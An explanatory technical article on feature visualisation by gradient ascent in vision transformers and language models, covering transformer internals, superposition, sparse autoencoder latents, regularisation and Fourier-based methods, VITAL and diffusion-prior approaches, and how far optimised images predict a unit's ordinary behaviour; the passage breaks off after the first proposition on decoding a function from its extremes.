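# Feature visualisation by gradient descent in transformers, and how far its results can be trusted across layers

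## Units, layers and the parts of a transformer

Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, is a way of finding out what one part of a neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from an arbitrary input, usually random noise, and gradually changes that input until the part responds as strongly as possible. The researcher then treats the resulting image or text as evidence of what the part detects. Researchers developed the method on convolutional networks, image classifiers that apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. They have since extended it to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models and many image models.

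### Activations, gradients and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, in which each number is the activation of one unit. A typical unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are set during training, and feature visualisation keeps them fixed while changing only the input.

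Suppose a unit with two inputs computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At the input (1, 1), its activation is 1. The gradient lists how fast the activation changes as each input changes. Here it is (2, −1), so the activation rises when x₁ increases or x₂ decreases. Adding one tenth of the gradient to the input gives (1.2, 0.9), where the activation is 1.5. The formula for a deep network is far longer, but backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass. Feature visualisation repeats such steps hundreds or thousands of times.

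The activations of a whole layer are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units. If three units have the activations (3, 0, 4), their projection on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and their projection on (0, 0, 1) is 4, the activation of the third unit alone. Directions matter because a feature, meaning some property of the input such as a curved edge, need not line up with a single unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from the vectors that language models use for words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if royalty and gender each had a direction.

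The target is the number the researcher maximises. It can be the activation of one unit at one position in the image, that unit's activation summed over all positions, the projection of the activations onto a direction, or the score of an output class.

### One patch and one word through a transformer block

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, built the vision transformer, or ViT, by feeding pieces of an image to a standard language architecture with as few changes as possible. Visualisation researchers have often used ViT-B/16, the smallest of the three sizes, which cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers, three colour values per pixel. A learned matrix maps them to 768 new numbers, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The two counts match by coincidence, since the next size up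 maps the same patch to 1,024 numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches. The model processes one extra vector, the class token, along with the patches and passes its final state to the classifier.

In a language model, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a stored vector for each one. The model then processes these vectors in much the same way as a vision transformer processes those of image patches.

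The vector for each patch or token is the start of its residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and at any depth it is simply the original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. ViT-B/16 has 12 blocks, and each block adds to the stream twice, once from an attention module and once from a feed-forward module:

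$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathrm{Norm}(z')).$$

The "z +" and "z′ +" terms are the skip connections. They carry the old vector past each module unchanged and add the module's output to it.

Normalisation comes before each module. LayerNorm, the version in ViT, subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some language models, such as Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. In both cases, multiplying a stream vector by ten barely changes what the module receives, so an optimiser has to change the vector's direction to increase a feed-forward neuron's activation.

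Attention is the only step that moves information from one patch or token to another. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads per block, and each head multiplies the normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers apiece. To update patch *i*, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every patch *j* and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one:

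$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64})}.$$

It then multiplies each patch's values by that patch's weight and adds up the results, and another matrix maps the sum back to 768 numbers for the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which patches the information comes from, while the values determine what that information is.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) opens with the question of why a model writes "has" and not "have" in the phrase "A report about the Impressionists has". The nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural, so the model needs information about "report" to get the verb right, and attention carries that information forward. In language models of this kind, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, whereas in a vision transformer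 every patch can use information from every other patch, from the first block on.

The feed-forward module works on each patch or token separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinearity acts on each of these (GELU, a smooth cousin of ReLU), and a second matrix brings them back down to 768. The 3,072 numbers after the nonlinearity are the feed-forward neurons. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for such values and use "unit" or "dimension" for single numbers anywhere else, a useful habit. They also rewrite the module's output, leaving out constant terms, as a sum over neurons,

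$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(x) = \sum_{u=1}^{3072} n_u\, w_u,$$

where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron *u* and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. A neuron therefore has two sides, the pattern that switches it on and the vector it then contributes. Feature visualisation examines only the first.

ViT-B/16 has 36,864 feed-forward neurons across its 12 blocks, and all of them read from and write to a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculated that a 50-layer model has a hundred neurons per stream dimension before its middle layer and another hundred after it, and they expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. The feed-forward nonlinearity acts on one coordinate at a time, which gives the space of neuron activations a "privileged basis", a set of axes that the architecture singles out. The residual stream has no such basis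 built in.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

Superposition is the storage of more features than a space has dimensions, and it may help explain how 768 numbers can carry information from so many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature occurred only rarely, it stored all five as directions at an angle to one another in the plane. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the readings for its neighbours also move slightly. Rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity can filter out small errors, so the benefit of storing more features can outweigh the interference. The experiment shows that superposition can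 arise in a toy network, but not how far it accounts for what happens in large ones.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

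People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity. The forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda to distinguish them: superposition among neurons makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, since there are more features than neurons, but polysemantic neurons can exist without it. For example, two features in a two-dimensional space can lie at right angles to each other, each halfway between the axes. Both coordinates then respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the space has as many dimensions as features, and projecting onto the two feature directions separates them exactly.

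Training can also directly favour a mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. The cause of the mixing matters for visualisation. Choosing a better direction fully solves the problem for tilted features, but under superposition even the right direction picks up some interference, which an optimiser maximising the activation can exploit.

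### Dataset examples and sparse autoencoder latents

The main alternative to optimising an input is to run the network over a large corpus and keep the natural inputs that activate the target most, called its dataset examples. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) shows both an optimised image and dataset examples for one neuron in the fifth block of a vision transformer. The optimised image looks like gravel. The strongest example from the ImageNet validation set, a standard collection of labelled photographs, shows a lizard on a pebbly road. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the lizard or the pebbles, but a patch-by-patch map of its activation is high on the pebbles and low on the lizard.

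Because single neurons are so often mixed, many researchers now choose different targets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate directions, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Each entry in the list is an SAE latent. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the activation of latent *i* on an activation vector *x* is

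$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i,$$

where the matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$ come from training. They took a layer of 512 neurons and analysed in detail a set of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

Latents do seem easier to read. In a blind comparison for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people rated SAE features as more interpretable than raw neurons at every layer, when ratings were averaged across three vision transformers (the original ViT, CLIP and DINOv2). But a latent's activation map can still mislead. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP latent whose map suggests an open mouth. When they traced which patches caused the activation, they found that the eyes and nose were also necessary, so "roaring face" was a better label. Attention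 had mixed information from across the image into the active patch. The gravel map likewise shows where the neuron is active, but not what activated it.

### From small digit networks to transformers

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They started from random noise and followed the gradient towards an input that strongly activates a unit, because they saw no need to search only among existing images. Their networks were small and trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 by 12. To their surprise, nine random starts per unit mostly led to the same pattern. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels the results were no longer consistent, and they suspected that the method had worked at first because the data were so simple.

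In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They maximised the score of a class and obtained images in which a person could recognise the object, which often appeared several times in the same image.

Two years later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google used such images to catch a classifier's mistake. In *Inceptionism*, the images they generated for the dumbbell class showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without an arm. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already detected, so that clouds turned into birds. They released the code that July as *DeepDream*, and the technique is now known by that name.

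In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made the technique systematic and published an image for every channel (one filter's responses across all positions) of GoogLeNet, also called Inception v1. The images for one unit showed cats, foxes and cars, and they concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the standard recipe to a transformer's queries, keys and values, they got high-frequency noise. Applying it to feed-forward neurons gave readable images, a result they repeated on 38 vision models. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, instead targeted single coordinates of a layer's 768-number hidden state in ViT-B/16, each summed over all tokens. They report fine textures in the first two layers and complex, image-wide patterns by the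 fifth.

Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradient descent cannot change it in small steps. Researchers therefore use the gradient only to propose token swaps, or do without it. SAE latents have become common targets in this work. *ContextBench* (2025) presents them as more precise than neurons, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tests four search methods on latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

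One question throughout this work is whether an optimised input describes the target's normal behaviour. Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation has an advantage over dataset examples because it separates what causes an activation from what only correlates with it. But a cause that never occurs in natural data may reveal little about how a unit responds to natural inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) doubt that optimised images explain how networks process natural ones at all.

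Much of the confidence in feature visualisation comes from results on convolutional channels and, in transformers, on feed-forward neurons. But the same procedure produced noise for queries, keys and values in the same transformers, so good results on one module are not enough to show that it works on another.

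## How gradient ascent turns noise into a feature image

### The objective and the loop

Let $x$ be the input image, which for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and let $f(x)$ be the target. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as

$$x^\star = \arg\max_x \big[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big].$$

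$R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some measure, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Only the activation counts when $\lambda = 0$, but when $\lambda$ is large, a smooth image can score higher than a rougher one that activates the target more.

No formula gives $x^\star$ directly for a deep network, so the software approaches it in steps:

1. Fill the image with random noise.
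2. Run the network forward, read off the target's activation and subtract the penalty.
3. Run backpropagation to get the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel.
4. Move every pixel a little way along its gradient, $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\big[f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

This finds a local maximum, a point that beats its immediate surroundings, and a different noise image may lead to a different one.

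Deep-learning software usually minimises a loss, so programmers give it the negative of the score, $L(x) = -f(x) + \lambda R(x)$. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta\nabla L$, which is the same as adding $\eta\nabla(f - \lambda R)$, so ascent on the score and descent on its negative produce identical images.

The number of steps varies between papers. For the images in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts each number's step to the size of its recent gradients. Zhu and Cangelosi took 1,000 steps, and Fel and colleagues took 256. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) shows how the image for one sparse autoencoder latent in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, changes from random noise to circular shapes and then to objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

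When the target is an output class, gradient ascent can maximise either the class's raw score, called a logit, or its probability. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If there are only two classes and both have a logit of 2, each gets a probability of 0.5. Lowering the other class's logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98 without adding any evidence for it. Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that they got better images from logits, though they add that this may be because softmax is harder to optimise through.

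### A unit with two pixels

A unit that reads an image of only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, shows most of what can happen:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a + 4b - 1), \qquad \sqrt{a^2+b^2} \le 1.$$

Without the limit on the input's length, the activation could grow forever.

While the unit is active, its gradient is (3, 4). The starting image is (0.2, 0.2), where the activation is 0.4. A step of size 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4), which changes the image to (0.5, 0.6) and raises the activation to 2.9. Another step gives (0.8, 1.0), whose length of 1.28 exceeds the limit, so the software shrinks the image to about (0.62, 0.78), where the activation is almost 4.0. With further steps, the image settles at (0.6, 0.8), where the pixels are in the same ratio as the weights.

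If the image starts at (0.1, 0.1), the sum inside the ReLU is −0.3, so the activation is zero and stays zero for every small change of the pixels. The gradient is therefore zero, and the image never changes. GELU, the nonlinearity in ViT's feed-forward modules, has a slope of about 0.27 at −0.3, so ascent from the same start would increase the activation. But GELU has its minimum near −0.75, and if the sum starts below that, ascent pushes it further down and the activation approaches zero. In either case, the practical remedy is to start from a new noise image.

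Now suppose that $b$ is zero in every natural image. The best natural input is then (1, 0), with an activation of 2. The activation ratio, which is the optimised activation divided by the best natural one, is 4/2 = 2. The optimised image correctly reflects the weights, since the unit responds more strongly to $b$ than to $a$. But it shows a pattern that no natural image contains, and the unit's activation on natural images depends only on $a$.

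### Why unconstrained images look like noise

In a real network, gradient ascent without constraints produces an image that looks like television static. The image is full of high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, and these patterns strongly activate the target.

Gradient ascent can raise the activation without producing a recognisable shape, partly because many tiny pixel changes add up. Suppose the gradient has an average size of 0.01 per pixel value. If the network behaves roughly linearly over small changes, shifting each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 15. No single shift is visible, and the increase doesn't depend on whether the shifts form a shape. Adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong, arise in the same way,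 and Zhu and Cangelosi point out that similar gradient steps can produce them.

The gradient also has its own fine structure. *Feature Visualization* traces some of it to pooling and to strided convolutions, which are filters that skip positions as they move across the image. Both create checkerboard patterns in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. Olah and colleagues did not consider this a full explanation. A vision transformer has no pooling, but it cuts the image into patches and multiplies each by the same matrix, which is a strided convolution, so a similar effect would be unsurprising.

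Fel and colleagues optimised ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on ViT, a vision transformer, using the standard constraints from *Feature Visualization*, and averaged the strength of each frequency. The optimised images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Images optimised on LeNet and VGG, two older convolutional networks, showed no such excess. Constraints that work on those networks may therefore be too weak for a transformer.

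### Penalties and random transformations

Total variation is the most direct penalty on noise. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{\mathrm{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|.$$

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) justifies the smoothness penalty on the grounds that photographs are smooth. Photographs also rarely contain extreme intensities, so a second penalty, on the sum of squared pixel values, discourages them.

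In the two-pixel example, total variation is just $|a-b|$. Once $\lambda$ reaches 0.5, the best image is (0.71, 0.71), with an activation of 3.95. The penalty barely lowers the activation, but the image no longer shows that $b$ matters more than $a$. In real images, the penalty similarly weakens edges, which are also sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback.

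A penalty is also an assumption about which images are likely. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that maximising $f - \lambda R$ amounts to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{f(x)}e^{-\lambda R(x)}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ acts as a prior, which sets how probable each image is before the target is taken into account. With a total variation penalty, this prior makes a flat grey image the most probable.

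Random transformations work differently. They replace the activation of one exact image with an average over altered copies,

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big],$$

where each step draws a new transformation $\tau$. Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels. For a unit that only takes a weighted sum, averaging over shifts is the same as blurring the weights, so a pattern whose light and dark pixels trade places under a one-pixel shift cancels out. If jitter swapped $a$ and $b$ half the time, the average gradient would be (3.5, 3.5), and ascent would again end at (0.71, 0.71).

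The full sequence in *Feature Visualization* pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. The transformer recipe of Ghiasi and colleagues uses colour shift, which multiplies each colour channel by a random factor and adds a random offset. As a result, a pattern that works only at one exact tint or contrast gains little on average.

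Adding noise changes each pixel by a small random amount. If the activation were a weighted sum of the pixels, noise that averages to zero wouldn't change the average gradient, so the effect of noise depends on the network's nonlinearities. Averaging over the noise mostly removes narrow peaks of activation that disappear when pixels change by 0.1, but keeps broad ones.

A single run yields a single image, and a unit may respond to several kinds of input. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes optimising several images at once, with an extra term that rewards differences between them:

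$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

Here $G_a$ is a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together in image $a$, a common measure of texture. For one GoogLeNet unit, the image optimised without the diversity term suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads, including the eyes. The set optimised with the term included images without eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture. Dataset examples, including a spoon with a similar texture and colour, supported that reading. But the diversity term can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, to the images.

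### Optimising frequencies instead of pixels

An image is also a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole frame to flips between neighbouring pixels. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ turns pixels into the strengths and positions of these waves, and its inverse turns them back. In the Fourier parameterisation the optimiser adjusts a list of wave coefficients $z$ in place of the pixels:

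$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z).$$

The weights $w$ multiply each coefficient and are larger for slow waves. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with a weight of 0.1 grows at a hundredth of its unweighted speed, because the weight is applied twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to pixels. Every image remains reachable, so the maxima stay where they were, but the search takes a different path, which changes the maximum it reaches first. Colours need separate treatment because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah and colleagues measured that correlation in the training images and optimised in colour coordinates that remove it.

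*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether this reparameterisation only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint. The paper reports that ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is merely slow. But the reparameterisation also seemed to reduce noise with every other constraint switched off.

Zhu and Cangelosi combined gradient ascent with random shifts, scalings and rotations on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. All four models produced red and black spots for the ladybird class. The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries, which they attributed to attention. But they used the same constraints for every model, and these may also have suited the transformer less well.

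MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, is the method of Fel and colleagues. It splits every coefficient into a magnitude $r$, the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which sets where its peaks fall. The magnitudes stay fixed at their average over ImageNet photographs, and only the phases change:

$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ImageNet}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

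The choice to optimise only the phase rests on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended more on phase than on magnitude. It halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need for $\lambda$. The only transformations needed are uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 and random crops that average about a quarter of the image.

Fixing the magnitudes guarantees a natural amount of fine detail, but it also prevents MACO from drawing some images. Evenly spaced stripes, for example, have nearly all their energy in a few waves, so MACO cannot draw them, even for a unit that detects exactly that pattern. The prescribed energy also has to go somewhere in the image, so some regions contain detail that is only filler. Fel and colleagues add a transparency mask that hides regions where the gradient stayed small, which helps the reader ignore this filler.

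They tested 500 class images per network on two transformers, FlexiViT and a ViT, and on the convolutional ResNetV2. Their plausibility score measures how far an image lies from photographs of its class in the network's intermediate layers, and lower is better. On the ViT, MACO scored 1,097, the Fourier parameterisation 1,817 and optimisation in pixels 1,920. The gap was smaller on FID, a standard distance between two sets of images based on a pretrained network's features, with MACO at 242, Fourier at 258 and pixels at 269. Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 84 per cent of the ViT's MACO images and 25 to 62 per cent of its Fourier images. FlexiViT gave similar results. These tests covered only output classes, not queries, keys or feed-forward neurons.

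The same work found that removing parts of the method produced images that activated the target more strongly but were less natural. On FlexiViT, the full MACO method reached an average logit of 5.1. Removing the transparency mask made little difference, but also removing the random crops raised the logit to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7. Over the same removals, FID worsened from 211 to 325. A lower logit does not always come with a more natural image, though. The Fourier method with its ten transformations reached a logit of only 3.2 and an FID of 259, both worse than MACO's.

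### Matching the features of natural images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the image to a set of reference photographs instead of maximising an activation. It adjusts the image until its activations, channel by channel and at several layers, have the same distribution as the photographs' activations. For an output class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a neuron inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most.

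The comparison works by sorting. Suppose a channel has the activations (5, 1, 3) at three positions of the generated image, and the references' sorted activations average (0, 2, 4). The largest value is paired with the largest, the next with the next, and so on, which gives the goal (4, 0, 2). The loss is the mean squared difference,

$$L_{\mathrm{SM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - z_i^{r})^2 = \frac{1 + 1 + 1}{3} = 1,$$

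and its gradient flows back to the pixels as usual. The activation of 5 counts as an error because it is too high. This discourages the repeated motifs common in activation maximisation, where twenty copies of a dog's eye score better than two. Small penalties on total variation and squared pixel values can remove leftover noise.

Sorting discards the positions of values within a channel, so the loss does not directly penalise misplaced parts. Görgün and colleagues report trouble with complex spatial arrangements and a loss of local detail. On the transformer ViT-L/32, some classes, such as scorpion and water snake, hardly appear.

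Matching every channel also means matching channels irrelevant to the target. For example, birds often appear with grass, so photographs that activate a beak detector also activate grass channels. For neurons inside the network, the method therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the target. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target's activation backwards and gives each earlier activation a share of it.

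Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on two transformers, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, and on three convolutional networks. The table gives the transformer results. "Own model" is the percentage of class images that the visualised network assigns to the intended class. "CLIP" is the percentage for which CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picks the right class name.

| Images | ViT-L/16, own model | ViT-L/16, CLIP | ViT-L/32, own model | ViT-L/32, CLIP |
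|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 25.3 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 44.3 | 3.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| VITAL | 99.8 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
| Correctly classified photographs | – | 64.8 | – | 65.8 |

VITAL's lead is large, but partly because it copies feature statistics from photographs of the class, and the scores rise with resemblance to the class. On ViT-L/16 its images even score higher than real photographs, which suggests that CLIP's score is higher for typical pictures. MACO also does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where most other classifiers recognised at least half of its ViT images. The two groups used different models and image sizes, so the method may be sensitive to its settings.

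The choice of features also matters for FID. On ViT-L/32, the published distances using the transformer's own features are 147 for VITAL and 2,319 for MACO, a factor of almost 16. With ResNet50's features, the supplement to *VITAL* gives 174 and 281, a factor of 1.6. VITAL is closer to the photographs in both cases, but the size of its lead depends mostly on which network supplies the features.

Scores for neurons inside a network are available only for ResNet50. Görgün and colleagues took 90 of its neurons and compared each method's images with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, a randomly chosen VITAL image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen photograph from that set 56 per cent of the time. The figure is 31 per cent for the Fourier method and 26 per cent for MACO. Images optimised under common constraints therefore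 often activate a neuron less than the best photographs do, so their activation has to be checked.

### Sampling with a diffusion model

Zhou and colleagues object to looking for a single best image, because in a space with many dimensions the most probable point can be very unlike the typical ones. For example, the most probable list of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution is all zeros, yet the chance that a random list lies within half the usual distance of it is below one in $10^{61}$. They propose instead to describe a target by how it changes the distribution of natural images.

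Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the target's activation. Among all distributions whose average activation is at least some level $m$, they choose the one closest to $p$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution is an exponential tilt:

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\beta$ grows with the required activation. Suppose the two-pixel unit meets only two natural images: (0.2, 0), with activation 0, in 99 per cent of cases, and (1, 0), with activation 2, in 1 per cent. At $\beta = 2$ the tilt raises the share of (1, 0) to 36 per cent, and at $\beta = 3$ to 80 per cent. The unconstrained optimum (0.6, 0.8) keeps a probability of zero however large $\beta$ becomes, because $p$ is zero there.

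Nobody can write down $p$ for real photographs, so a diffusion model stands in for it. Such a model learns to remove noise from images, and when it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it generates new pictures. EnergyDPS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds gradient ascent to this process. At each denoising step it

1. predicts the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ from the current noisy image $x_i$,
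2. takes the ordinary denoising step, and
3. adds $\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat{x}_0)$, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size, to push the result towards higher activation.

The push stops once the activation passes a preset cap. The proof that such a sampler produces exactly $q_\beta$ applies only to an idealised version, which needs a correction that cannot be computed in general. In practice, the sampler uses the gradient at the predicted image instead.

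They tested EnergyDPS on a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, rather than on a transformer. They generated images for 100 latents of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and tuned each method to reach a similar average activation (16.5 for MACO and 16.2 for EnergyDPS). EnergyDPS scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality, with 0.58 against 0.42 on QualiCLIP and 6.8 against 4.5 on NRQM, but took 96 seconds per image compared with 48 for MACO. Both measures rate how good an image looks without reference to the latent, so on their own they cannot show that the image describes it. Raters in a small blind study also found the EnergyDPS images clearer.

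Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, drop the optimisation of individual images. They train a small network to arrange CLIP's image descriptions by how strongly each image activates the target. To make a new picture, they move an existing image's description towards the high-activation end and pass the result to a frozen diffusion model. They applied the method to units of SimCLR, an image model trained without labels, and to regions of the human visual cortex. The pictures look realistic, but no gradient from the target reaches the pixels, so the detail comes from the diffusion model.

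### What a prior supplies and what it hides

With all these methods, a stronger prior may make an image easier to read by adding content unrelated to the target. *Feature Visualization* warned that with a learned prior, it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the prior and which from the model being studied. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their benchmark. Some studies have now tested this concern directly.

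Zhou and colleagues held the activation of a DINOv3 latent roughly level while steering the pictures towards a text prompt about a great white shark. Over four samples, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the pictures changed markedly. Steering towards an arbitrary reference photograph had the same effect. This steering was deliberate and much stronger than an ordinary prior, but it shows that very different pictures can produce a similar activation, so something other than the target must determine the rest of the picture.

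They also replaced the general diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but NRQM barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. An image-quality score can therefore fail to show that the generator was trained only on faces. They conclude that any explanation should be read relative to its prior.

The reference photographs in VITAL have a similar influence. In a test on ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, which changed the content of the resulting pictures considerably. According to the supplement to *VITAL*, ResNet50 still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class, the same as before, but CLIP's recognition rate dropped from 67 to 47 per cent.

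In another of their examples, the mushroom class "agaric", plain matching produces a whole mushroom with its stem. With relevance weighting, only the cap and the colour of its spore print remain, which suggests that the network classifies by those and that the rest is surplus. The whole mushroom is easier to recognise but less faithful to the network. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, and they use the version without relevance weighting for output classes.

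A prior can also hide what the target responds to. If natural images always have $b = 0$, a perfect natural-image prior returns (1, 0) for the two-pixel unit, which doesn't show that $b$ has the larger weight. This result is a fair description of how the unit behaves on natural images, but a poor guide to how it behaves on unusual ones. Fel and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that a visualisation may have to leave the natural spectrum to expose a spurious feature.

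It therefore helps to run the same target under a weak prior and a strong one, and to record the activation each time. Details that appear only under the strong prior may have come from it. In the two-pixel case, the weak-prior run would end at (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 4, and the strong-prior run at (1, 0) with an activation of 2. Comparing them would show the role of $b$.

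## What a unit's strongest input says about its ordinary behaviour

Even a perfect feature visualisation shows only the input that produces a unit's strongest response. Most of the inputs a unit receives are far from that one, and a researcher who concludes from the image that the unit detects gravel is making a prediction about these ordinary inputs. Geirhos and colleagues examined how reliable such predictions can be, using proofs that cover neural networks in general and an experiment on one convolutional network.

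### Predicting a function from its extremes

Treat the unit as a function $f$ that takes a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. In the proofs, the researcher gets more than gradient ascent can promise, namely the exact weakest input, the exact strongest input and the activation at each:

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four items into a guess at the whole function. It could be a formula or the judgement of a person looking at two pictures. The error $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f))\rVert_\infty$ is the largest gap between the guess and the true activation over all possible inputs.

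Some accuracy comes for free. By Proposition 1, there is a decoder that achieves, for every $f$,

$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f))\rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

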